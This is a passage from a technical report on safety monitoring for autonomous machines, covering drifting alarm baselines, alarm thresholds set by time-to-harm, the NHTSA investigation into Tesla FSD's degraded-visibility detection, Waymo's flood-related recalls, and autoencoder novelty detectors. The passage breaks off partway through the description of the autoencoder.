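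Engineers can also use such an average as the baseline, which then adjusts as new readings arrive. They don't have to reset the expected value whenever a season changes or a part ages harmlessly. But the baseline can also adjust to a fault, so that the monitor treats faulty readings as normal.

Suppose the drive motor's bearing wears slowly and adds 0.1 °C a day. The monitor compares each day's reading with its baseline, then moves the baseline a tenth of the way towards the reading. Every day the fault widens the gap by 0.1 °C and the update closes a tenth of it. The gap therefore stops growing when a tenth of it equals 0.1 °C, which is at 1 °C. In general it settles at

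gap = drift per day ÷ λ

After 300 days the motor has warmed from 50 to 80 °C, where damage begins, but the residual is still around 1 °C, well below the 6 °C alarm threshold. Scatter would set off an alarm about once in 130 days, compared with about once in 290 days for a healthy motor with the same monitor, so operators could easily dismiss the two or three alarms they got. If the baseline had stayed at 50 °C, there would have been an even chance of an alarm within about a month.

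A cumulative sum of the residuals could still detect a gap of 1 °C, which is half a standard deviation. If the wear were ten times slower, the gap would be 0.1 °C, and the sum would accumulate almost nothing.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulated robot tasks. It describes a learned monitor that predicts during a task whether the robot will fail, and adjusts its alarm threshold with experience. When the monitor updated its threshold after every attempt, it flagged only 29.4 per cent of failing attempts before they ended. When it updated only after successful attempts, it flagged 94.1 per cent. Updating after failures probably raised the threshold until other failures looked normal.

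The rule that missed most failures raised false alarms in only 0.5 per cent of successful attempts, compared with 8.2 per cent for the better rule. An operator who judged the monitor only by its false alarms would therefore have chosen the worse rule.

Never updating the monitor has a drawback too. On another set of tasks, a frozen monitor gave an early alarm on 39 per cent of failing attempts, compared with 48 per cent for the updating monitor. An alarm counted as early if it came before the shortest time in which the robot had ever succeeded, which may still be too late to prevent the failure. Even with the good rule, false alarms rose to between 19 and 37 per cent when several conditions drifted at once.

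Learning only from successes also requires judging each attempt correctly. This is easy when the robot either picks up a cup or doesn't, but much harder with wear. Curiosity could complete a drive while tearing its wheels a little further, and a monitor that learned from every completed drive would have classified the damage as normal. The SMAP pilot, which retrained its networks every three days, carried a similar risk.

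A simple safeguard is to keep the original baseline and check how far the new one has moved from it. In the motor example, an alarm set to go off when the baseline has moved 2 °C in total would do so after about a month. The monitor still has to correct for air temperature, since otherwise the first hot week would also move the baseline by 2 °C.

### Setting the alarm by the time left

The methods so far detect that something has changed, but operators also need to know whether there is time to respond. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, give a rule that works backwards from the point of harm:

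alarm level ≤ limit − e − ρH

Here e is the furthest the measurement could be below the true value, ρ is the fastest rate at which the variable can grow, and H is the time needed to detect the problem and complete the response. The alarm level must also be above the highest normal reading, or normal readings would set off the alarm.

In their example, a robot's position error must not exceed 0.50 m. The error is normally at most 0.10 m but can grow by up to 0.02 m a day, and maintenance can take seven days. Ignoring measurement error, the alarm must therefore be set at 0.50 − 7 × 0.02 = 0.36 m or lower. An alarm at 0.45 m could leave only two and a half days for maintenance.

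If the error can instead grow by 0.08 m a day, it can grow by 0.56 m in a week, which is more than the entire limit, so no alarm level would work. Yang and colleagues say engineers should then change the design or the operation, for example by slowing the growth or responding faster. If they can respond within three days, an alarm at 0.26 m would work. More frequent cleaning may help less than it seems to, because it can remove dirt without slowing the buildup of new dirt.

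The same calculation works for the drive motor. Damage begins at 80 °C, the temperature rises by 1 °C a day, and a reading could be 6 °C too low. If the operators need a week to plan a new route, the alarm must come at 80 − 6 − 7 = 67 °C or below. A healthy motor almost never reads above 56 °C, so the operators can set the alarm anywhere from 56 to 67 °C and get few false alarms.

It also helps to record how far the machine is from a limit, not only whether it has crossed it. In another example by Yang and colleagues, a robot must complete 99 per cent of its control cycles within 100 milliseconds. The time within which it completes that share rises from 60 to 88 milliseconds, so it still passes, but its margin shrinks from 40 milliseconds to 12. Yang and colleagues also propose a combined alarm score for several such variables, but note that it stays at zero until one of them has crossed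 its threshold.

Operators may later want to relax an alarm level because the alarms bother them. Yang and colleagues recommend that only the person or body responsible for accepting the remaining risk be allowed to do this, and that they record the decision. Otherwise a series of small, reasonable-looking changes can use up the time the alarm was meant to provide.

### A limit that depends on where the robot is

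The patrolling robot from the first section needs a more complicated alarm, because the time the robot needs to respond depends on its position. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* assigns each area an uncertainty that shrinks while the robot observes the area and grows otherwise. In a worked example with two areas, the uncertainty of an unobserved area grows by up to 15 per cent a second and must not exceed 4.

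At full speed, a robot at the edge of the first area nearest the second needs three seconds to bring the second area into view. The uncertainty there can grow by a factor of 1.15³ = 1.52 in that time, so it must be no higher than 4/1.52 = 2.63 when the robot sets off. From the far edge of the first area, the trip takes five seconds and the highest safe value is 1.99, so an alarm at 4 would come too late for either trip.

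A monitor can work out such combinations of position and uncertainty in advance and store them as a set. While the robot runs, the monitor only has to check whether the current state is in the set, and it raises an alarm when the state leaves it. Engineers call this an invariant set because a system that starts inside it can remain inside.

"Can remain" could mean that the set contains every state from which some series of commands keeps all areas below their limits. The paper's definition is stricter and requires the robot to remain in the set whatever permitted command it carries out. Taken literally, this rules out almost every state, because standing still is a permitted command, and any area out of view will exceed its limit if the robot stands still for long enough.

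The less strict definition has a different problem. The monitor checks each area separately because one set for the whole system takes very long to compute. For the two-area example, the full set took 3,319 seconds on a laptop, while the two separate sets took 2.4 and 3.4 seconds. If the robot is halfway between the areas, two seconds from each, and both have an uncertainty of 3, it can reach either one in time, because the uncertainty on arrival will be 3 × 1.15² = 3.97, still within the limit. But it can't reach both in time, because the other area will then be a second away from exceeding the limit. Both separate checks would pass even though one area was certain to exceed it.

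The paper proves that the separate checks are equivalent to the full one, but the proof relies on the strict definition, so it is unclear what the sets in the experiment guaranteed. The proof also assumes that the uncertainties of the areas are independent. In the paper's example, this assumption fails when smoke drifts across several areas during a fire and makes them all more uncertain at once.

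The experiment's early warnings support the basic idea, and each check took only about 0.3 milliseconds. However, the paper does not give the warning time in seconds. The researchers also ran few trials, and they set up the patrol to fail, so the experiment shows little about how often the monitor would interrupt a healthy patrol.

### What engineers need to know beforehand

All of these methods require engineers to choose a variable that the hazard affects and a stable baseline or known limit to compare it with. To tell whether the alarm will come early enough, engineers also need a bound on how fast the situation can get worse.

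Checking the obvious variable against a fixed limit can miss a hazard. Yang and colleagues describe a robot that must stay far enough from people to be able to stop in time. When it can brake at 2.0 m/s² and has a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, it needs 1.90 m. If its braking weakens to 1.2 m/s², its reaction time grows by 0.06 seconds, and its position measurements become less certain by 0.10 m, it needs 2.86 m. A monitor with a fixed limit of 1.90 m will then raise no alarm when someone stands 2.0 m away, although the robot is 0.86 m too close. Engineers have to measure the braking and reaction time as well, and recalculate the limit from them.

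A baseline can become outdated even if every part of the machine works as before. In another of their examples, robots succeed in 98, 95, 86 and 94 per cent of attempts at four kinds of work. At first the hardest kind makes up only 5 per cent of the work, and the overall success rate is 96.2 per cent. When the hardest kind grows to 20 per cent, mostly at the expense of the easiest, the overall rate falls to 94.25 per cent. If the operator requires 95 per cent, the fleet no longer meets the requirement, even though the robots are as good at each kind of work as before. A monitor that reads only the robots' sensors may not detect this change, so the operator also has to record what work the robots are doing.

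The bound on the rate is often the hardest of these to obtain. Yang and colleagues caution that a rate estimated from limited observations is not a worst case, and that abrupt faults need separate treatment. Spirit's slip in the hills, for example, could jump within a single step, and an alarm level calculated from slow changes on earlier drives would not have warned of the jump.

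## Tesla's monitor for poor visibility

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes. It relies entirely on cameras to see the road, and glare, fog and airborne dust can impair them. Tesla therefore added a monitor, called the degradation detection system, which is meant to detect impaired visibility and warn the driver. It has far less time to act than a monitor that checks a motor for wear, because a car at motorway speed can lose sight of the road within a few seconds.

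The warning is part of the safety design because the driver is the backup. Tanya Topka, who directs the Office of Defects Investigation at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reminded Tesla in 2025 that its manuals require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. An attentive driver can see fog, but doesn't view the road through the cameras. Low sun may blind a camera while the driver, behind a visor, can see clearly. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes condensation inside a camera's housing, which the driver can notice only in the camera's picture.

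Tesla's cars used to have radar as well as cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed the monitor when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

### What the regulator has reported so far

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes. In one, a Model Y killed a pedestrian (*Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*). On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. A companion NHTSA document with the same title (2026) lists nine crashes, including the fatal one, and six more recent incidents that may be related.

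NHTSA observed that, in the crashes it reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. It found further crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA still calls the defect "alleged" and says the data "raise concerns". Electrek reports that an engineering analysis typically takes up to 18 months, after which NHTSA either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

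The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the crash prompted the update. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is much weaker than saying it would have prevented them, and it implies that the other six would have happened anyway. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

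### Tesla's answer to glare

Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability. According to NHTSA, Tesla claims this eliminates degradation from glare. The name suggests that the software reads the sensor's raw light counts instead of a processed picture, which could help if the processing discards faint differences.

Suppose each pixel can count up to 10,000 photons per exposure. A dark car sends 1,000 to one pixel, and the road behind it sends 1,100 to the next. Glare adds 5,000 to both, so they read 6,000 and 6,100. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N typically varies by √N, here about 78. The difference of 100 is hard to see in two pixels, but averaging 100 pixels on each side reduces the variation to about 8 and makes the car's edge clear. If glare adds 10,000 instead, every pixel reaches its maximum and no software can recover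 the difference from that exposure. A shorter exposure might avoid this, so Tesla's claim is plausible for some glare, but "eliminates" seems too strong.

The claim also doesn't cover fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera. Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which a dark object keeps only 5 per cent of its contrast. If visibility is V, the share of contrast left at distance d is about

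C = e^(−3d/V)

When visibility is 100 m, an object 50 m away keeps 22 per cent of its contrast, and one 200 m away keeps 0.25 per cent. A camera that needs 5 per cent of the contrast to detect an object has a range of 100 m. If better processing reduces that threshold to 1 per cent, the range increases to about 153 m, so a fivefold gain in sensitivity extends the range by only about half.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests, asked Tesla whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash. The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about individual crashes and photon counting. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public version of the answers, no recall and no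 final finding. Tesla may have replied in confidence, since NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that an earlier reply had no public version.

### When a blind camera reports an empty road

Driving software turns camera images into a list of nearby objects. If the list contains no car, either the road is empty or the camera can't see the car that is there.

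Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a stopped car is within the next 100 m, and in clear air the software detects 99.9 per cent of such cars. If it lists none, the chance that one is there anyway is

0.1 × 0.001 / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9) ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 9,000. In dust that cuts the detection rate to 20 per cent, the same empty list leaves a chance of

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.08

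or about one in 12. Software that doesn't know about the dust will treat the road as 700 times safer than it is.

The monitor has to detect the dust from the same images. It can look for washed-out contrast, blurred edges or overexposed patches. In its letter, NHTSA asks how many of the training images for two Tesla components, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", show fog, glare or dust, and what their classification thresholds are. This suggests that both are learned classifiers, but Tesla has not publicly explained how they work.

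An image can also look normal while hiding a hazard. In 2016 a Tesla running Autopilot, the company's earlier driver-assistance system, drove into the side of a lorry's trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. According to the Tesla news site Teslarati, the company said the cameras had failed to distinguish the trailer's white side from a brightly lit sky. A working camera records a bright, smooth area when it points at the sky, so a monitor that checks for degraded images might have found nothing wrong. NHTSA asked Tesla at the time how the system could detect that input from its cameras and other sensors was "compromised or degraded".

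The monitor could instead estimate how far the camera can see and compare this with the car's stopping distance. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 7 m/s² takes 64 m to stop, plus 45 m if the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, so the camera has to see at least 109 m. If the software can follow lane markings for only 60 m, the car should slow to about 20 m/s. This check would work even if fog thickens so slowly that each image looks like the last. It can still fail in glare, which may hide a vehicle straight ahead while leaving the lane markings visible.

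If the software has been tracking a car 40 m ahead and the car disappears from its list without changing lanes, the camera has probably lost sight of it, which is another sign of poor visibility. A monitor could raise an alarm immediately, but this would not help in the crashes where FSD never detected the vehicle ahead.

Radar would supply an independent measurement that fog and glare hardly affect. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that ordinary radar adds more noise than information and makes driving less safe. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla decided to use only cameras. Electrek disputes this and points to radars that were already available.

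Musk's argument has some merit for steering, because the software must resolve conflicting readings, but it is weaker for a monitor. A radar too imprecise to steer by could still detect something solid ahead when the camera system detects nothing, and the car could then slow down and alert the driver. Echoes from bridges and road signs would cause some false alarms. Radar also doesn't guarantee detection, since the car in the 2016 crash had it.

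During the first phase of the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA says appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. The document is not public, but Electrek guesses from the title that it "almost certainly" shows radar detecting what cameras miss.

### How many seconds a warning needs

NHTSA asked Tesla for several time intervals:

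- from the moment the fog, dust or glare comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to keep driving
- from recognition until the driver gets an alert
- from the alert until the system disengages and hands control to the driver.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when dust hides a stopped lorry 200 m ahead. The alert comes one second after the monitor detects the dust, and the driver takes two more seconds to start braking. Both delays are invented for this example. The car keeps its speed until the driver brakes, then slows at 7 m/s².

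| Time to recognise the dust | Distance left at the alert | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 140 m | 80 m | Stops 16 m short |
| 2 seconds | 110 m | 50 m | Hits the lorry at 51 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 80 m | 20 m | Hits it at 90 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 50 m | None | Hits it at 108 km/h |

The monitor detects the dust before impact in every row, but one extra second of delay turns a safe stop into a crash at 51 km/h.

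The car could gain time by slowing on its own as soon as the monitor detects the dust. In the second row, gentle braking at 3 m/s² from that moment would slow it to 21 m/s by the time the driver reacted. The car would then stop 32 m short of the lorry. NHTSA asked Tesla whether FSD brakes or slows in this way at or before disengagement.

Slowing for a nonexistent hazard can cause a rear-end collision, and drivers who get frequent false alerts learn to ignore real ones. If a monitor checks once a second and wrongly detects poor visibility once in 100,000 checks, it gives a false alert about every 28 hours of driving. If dangerous loss of visibility happens once in 1,000 hours, the driver gets about 36 false alerts for each real one. NHTSA asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking, and to state whether any of them also made the monitor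 miss more real hazards.

In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on safety. A gentler alert makes sense if most alerts are false or minor, but without a chime, drivers will notice it only if they look at the screen. At 30 m/s, a car travels another 60 m if the driver notices the alert two seconds late.

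The driver also has to know that an alert requires action. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including Tesla's claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each overstated what FSD could do. A footnote on Tesla's website does state that FSD requires active supervision. No public evidence shows whether any of these statements influenced the drivers who crashed.

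In release notes from November, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla promises better speed handling in bad weather and less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving modes. The driver has more time to react if the car slows down early enough in fog, but if it doesn't, a less attentive driver makes every row of the table worse. A rule that forbids FSD in dense fog would not depend on the driver's reactions, but the car would still have to recognise the fog.

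### Crashes that are missing from the record

A manufacturer with millions of cars can also monitor the whole fleet. If crashes in fog become more frequent after an update, that may reveal a fault that no single car could detect. The manufacturer must be able to find the relevant crashes, but Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for parts of the period under investigation.

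The trend in recorded crashes would still have been usable if Tesla had missed the same share of crashes throughout, but a changing share can hide or reverse the trend. Suppose an update reduces crashes in fog from 20 a year to 16, while better labelling raises the share that the company can identify from 50 to 75 per cent. The recorded number then rises from 10 to 12, and the update seems to have done harm. If crashes instead rise from 12 to 18 while the share identified falls from 75 to 50 per cent, the company records nine in both years.

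When there are so few crashes, missing some makes it especially hard to tell whether an update worked. Suppose a fleet normally has nine recorded crashes of this kind a year, but has six in the year after an update. If crashes happen independently, a year with six or fewer would occur about one time in five even if the update did nothing. With four times as many crashes, a drop from 36 to 24 or fewer would happen by chance only about one time in 40.

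The onboard monitor can bias the fleet's records too. A company that searches its logs for crashes with a poor-visibility alert will find those where the monitor worked, even if late, but miss those where it detected nothing. NHTSA's definition avoids this by also counting crashes where a later assessment or a customer's complaint indicates poor visibility. It includes any crash in which FSD was engaged at some point in the 15 seconds before impact, even if the software had already handed over control.

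Crash counts also have to be compared with miles driven. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by weather. If drivers start using FSD more often in fog, crashes in fog can increase without any change in the software.

Late reports delay the regulator's monitoring. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) opened a separate inquiry into Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes. Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice. Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash seven months after it happened, but whether that broke the rules depends on when Tesla learned of the crash. NHTSA opened its investigation less than four months after receiving the report, so an earlier report might have led to an earlier investigation.

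Outsiders can check even less, because Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep some incident information confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked the agency to withhold marked information about 22 reported incidents, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) did the same for eight. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) also raises the problem of redacted federal records. A report that a system was engaged doesn't show that it caused the crash or that visibility was poor. A June letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026) alleges that Tesla promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics, but this allegation is not an NHTSA finding.

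Two separately compiled lists of crashes can be used to estimate how many crashes are missing from both. Suppose a company's logs identify 20 crashes in poor visibility, police reports identify 10, and five appear on both lists. The logs contain half of the crashes that the police found. If they also contain half of all the others, the total is about 40, of which 15 are on neither list. However, severe crashes are more likely to appear on both lists, which would make this estimate too low.

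## Waymo's robotaxis and flooded roads

In the crashes under investigation, Tesla's monitor detected poor visibility late or not at all. On 20 April 2026, a driverless taxi in San Antonio, Texas, detected floodwater ahead and slowed down, but still drove in. The taxi belonged to Waymo, a sister company of Google, and had no driver on board to overrule the software.

### A car that slowed down and drove on

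NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a form that Waymo filled in itself, states that the empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit, detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, and recovering it took most of a day, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. About two weeks earlier, another empty Waymo had got stuck in high water elsewhere in the city. Nobody was hurt either time.

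Waymo restricted its operations on the day of the accident, and four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems, all in cars that can run without a driver. Waymo said the defect was that a car "may slow but not stop" on faster roads when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. It left the cause field on the recall form blank, so outsiders can't tell why the software responded as it did, or whether the same fault could occur on slower streets.

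Slowing down is a sensible response to water of unknown depth, as long as the car stops at the edge if it still can't judge the depth. Cameras and lidar mostly register the surface, but a car with an accurate map could estimate the depth from the shape of the road. If the road descends into a dip at a gradient of 5 per cent and the water begins 8 m before the lowest point, the water at that point is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 m deep. If the car misplaces the water's edge by 2 m, the estimate is off by 0.1 m.

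That error matters because 12 to 18 inches (30 to 46 cm) of water can carry away most vehicles, according to the City of San Antonio's *Flood Awareness Week* (2026). The calculation also ignores the current and assumes the flood hasn't washed away the road.

### Monitoring the weather as well as the water

Waymo's interim remedy was to restrict where and when its cars drove, which did not require them to judge water depth any better. Waymo tightened its weather-related controls and changed its maps to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain, the term in road-vehicle standards for the roads, weather and other circumstances in which a system is approved to run.

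The cars still look for water on the road, but Waymo also relies more on precursors, conditions that tend to come before a hazard, such as heavy rain or a flood alert. Waymo's June recall over closed construction zones included a similar interim restriction on freeway driving, according to NHTSA.

Precursors can give a fleet time to leave the streets. Suppose cars can safely drive through up to 15 cm of water, the water in a low street rises by 2 cm every ten minutes, and Waymo needs 45 minutes to get its cars to higher ground. The water would rise by 9 cm in that time, so under Yang and colleagues' rule, which sets an alarm by the time left, Waymo must order the cars out when the water reaches 15 − 9 = 6 cm. In a downpour that fills the street four times as fast, the water would rise by 36 cm in those 45 minutes. That is more than the 15 cm limit, so Waymo would have to act before there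 was any water on the road to measure.

Maps help because floods often recur in the same places. San Antonio's list of its ten most dangerous low-water crossings, where roads dip close to a stream, records 173 rescues from 2015 to 2025, 46 of them at a single crossing on Salado Creek. Many of these crossings are only inches deep when a storm begins, so a car that measured the depth correctly might still drive in just before the water rose. A taxi service could avoid ten crossings in heavy rain with little disruption. However, rescue counts cover only places where people have already got into trouble, and a blocked drain can flood a street with no such history.

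On Christmas Day 2025, before the recall, Waymo paused service in San Francisco because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that San Antonio had two flash flood warnings on the day of the accident, both tagged "Considerable". The article doesn't give their times, so it is unclear whether they came early enough for Waymo to keep the car off that road.

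Waymo was supposed to replace the interim remedy with a final one. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the remedy. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public version of such a report and no final remedy.

### A flood that came before the alert

On 20 May, a month after the interim remedy took effect, more than two inches (5 cm) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road and stopped. Waymo said the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's other internal triggers could take effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Debris in the storm drains had made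 the flooding worse, and a rain forecast alone would not have shown that.

The precursors gave no warning, so the cars had to handle the water themselves. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), was in one that got stuck three times on one trip. It first tried to pull over for safety but chose a flooded church car park, and a Waymo agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, so this time it may not have detected the water. Finally, it took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge and got stuck again, while other cars were getting through more easily in the left lane.

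Those other cars gave a useful clue to the water's depth, even if the road surface wasn't visible. Each stranded taxi could also serve as a warning to the rest of the fleet, as the first drone crash at Pendleton could have for the second drone. Waymo has not said publicly whether its software uses either kind of evidence.

Alerts and the cars' own detection can also fail together, because the floods that alerts miss are often sudden, and sudden floods may also be harder for the cars to detect.

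Roads can also flood for reasons unrelated to weather, such as a burst water main. The Atlanta newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond in that case, and Waymo did not answer. Weather monitoring misses these floods, and only better detection or a better response on the road can close that gap.

### When stopping blocks the street

Waymo said it had been tracking San Francisco's 18 November storm for hours, had reduced its fleet, and was in contact with emergency officials, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Downtown got 59 mm of rain, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo paused service at about 11 a.m., but by then some of its cars had stopped in flooded streets.

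Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one robotaxi that stood in a flooded crosswalk, forcing other drivers to go round it, and another that idled in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, counted at least five immobilised cars. One had stopped in the least flooded lane, which other traffic needed. A passenger in another car said that after half an hour of failed attempts, operators moved it remotely to the right-hand lane. The reports don't establish which cars stopped because their software had detected water and which ones the water had disabled.

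The San Antonio car failed to stop when it should have, while cars in San Francisco stopped where they obstructed traffic or couldn't easily get out. Both are failures of response. A rule that only made cars more likely to stop would reduce the first kind of failure but make the second more common.

A driverless car that stops can still be in danger if its surroundings change, although engineers often treat stopping as the safe fallback because a stationary car can't run into anything. Suppose a car stops in 10 cm of water that rises by 1 cm a minute. If help takes half an hour, as it did for that passenger, the water will be 40 cm deep, which is enough to carry away many vehicles. A stopped car can also delay an ambulance. During San Francisco's power outage in December 2025, Waymo (2025) told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, to avoid adding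 to congestion or obstructing emergency vehicles.

A car that meets water therefore needs somewhere to go. While the road behind is still dry, it can turn round or reverse to a side street, and the software should decide to do so before the car enters the water. If the car is already in shallow water, the best option may be to keep moving slowly towards higher ground, if the map and the traffic ahead suggest the water gets no deeper. If neither is possible, stopping at the edge of the road is usually better than stopping in the middle of a junction. Remote operators can help with a few cars, but they may not be able to help them all when a storm strands many at once.

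### Pausing on a forecast

Waymo resumed service the next day, then paused it again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storm arrived. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote in a blog post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務* reports that, by the time of the pause, forecasters expected less rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of. This doesn't make the pause a mistake, because the city was also expecting king tides, the highest of the year, which can flood low coastal roads without any rain. A monitor that used only the rain forecast might have let the cars run during the highest tides, which were due on Tuesday and Wednesday mornings, because the heaviest rain was due on Tuesday night, at low tide.

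| Cause of the flood | Early warning | Usual lead time | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large storm | Forecasts, flood alerts | Hours to days | The storm weakens, and the pause was unnecessary |
| Sudden downpour | Rain radar, rain gauges | Minutes | The street floods before the alert |
| King tide | Tide tables | Months or longer | Wind and rain raise the water further |
| Burst water main | None from the weather | None | Only cars or people nearby can detect it |

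Acting on precursors reduces service. After the May flood, Atlanta had no Waymo rides for a week. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) also lists pauses in Nashville and four Texas cities. Suppose a city has flood alerts on 15 days a year, and its streets flood on five days, four of them with an alert. A service that pauses for every alert shuts down on 11 days when no street floods, and still has cars out on one day when streets flood. If it also pauses whenever forecasters expect heavy rain, it may avoid that last flood but lose several more weeks of service.

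Pauses may also create safety risks. People who can't get a robotaxi may travel in a human-driven car instead, as Knudsen did after her third stop, and human drivers don't reliably avoid floods. The City of San Antonio cites a National Weather Service estimate that more than half of American flood deaths involve vehicles driven into flooded roads.

Waymo also can't easily tell from a pause whether it was necessary, because cars that stay in their depots don't get stuck whether or not the streets flood. It could use the city's records of flooded roads to check how many of its usual routes were under water during each pause. It could also send out cars with trained staff on board, as it did in San Antonio while it was not carrying passengers there.

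### What 170 million miles can show

Waymo can fairly reply that its cars have a good overall record. By Waymo's own data, over 170 million fully autonomous miles, its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, reports the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. The company compares its crashes with those of average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). This is useful evidence about the risk on an ordinary trip, but much weaker evidence about the risk in floods, because flooded roads make up a tiny share of the miles.

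Suppose that over 170 million miles, human drivers would have 170 crashes, or one per million miles, and a robotaxi fleet has 20. The fleet is then 8.5 times safer on average. Now suppose that one mile in 100,000, or 1,700 miles in total, is on a flooded road, and that the robotaxis crash there once every 500 miles. That adds three or four crashes. The fleet is still about seven times safer on average, although its crash rate on flooded roads is 2,000 times the human average for all roads.

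People would also crash much more often on flooded roads than they do on average, so a fair comparison would set robotaxis against people who meet the same kind of flood. There appear to be no public figures for that, and any figures would cover few encounters. A fleet that met 60 flooded roads without a crash could still have a true crash rate of 5 per cent per encounter, because a fleet with that rate would get through 60 encounters without a crash about one time in 20.

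A fleet that pauses in storms drives more of its miles in good weather. Unless a comparison with human drivers accounts for weather, it makes the fleet look somewhat safer than its driving alone justifies.

An injury rate would not count the San Antonio accident, because the car was empty. That was luck rather than a result of the software, since Waymos have also got stuck in floods in Phoenix with passengers on board. It would also not count the cars that blocked San Francisco's streets. To find out whether a final remedy works, Waymo would have to count how often its cars meet flooded roads and record each time whether the car detected the water, what it did next, and how long it took to get clear.

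## Learned detectors of unfamiliar scenes

Waymo's engineers can train software to look for floodwater because they know that roads flood, but they can't do this for a hazard they haven't thought of. A novelty detector avoids this problem by learning only what normal scenes look like and raising an alarm when a new image differs too much from them.

Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues (2021), in *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards*, tested this idea for robots that explore indoors. Their motivating case was a drone that inspects aqueduct tunnels several kilometres long, out of contact with its operators. If the drone crashes, the operators lose it and may never learn what it hit. If it turns back at anything unusual, they can study the images and, if the object was harmless, tell the drone to ignore it next time.

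### How an autoencoder scores an image

The researchers collected more than 200,000 labelled frames: 143,070 from simulated drone flights through tunnels, 12,040 from a real drone in a factory, and 52,607 from a wheeled robot in a university's service corridors. They trained their detectors only on normal frames, then tested them on a mixture of normal frames and 13 kinds of anomaly, including mist, puddles and a dirty lens.

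The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to redraw it from the compressed version. It worked in four steps:

1. Software shrank the camera frame from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64.
2. The first half of the network reduced the 4,096 brightness values of a greyscale frame to 16 numbers.
3. The second half redrew the image from those 16 numbers.
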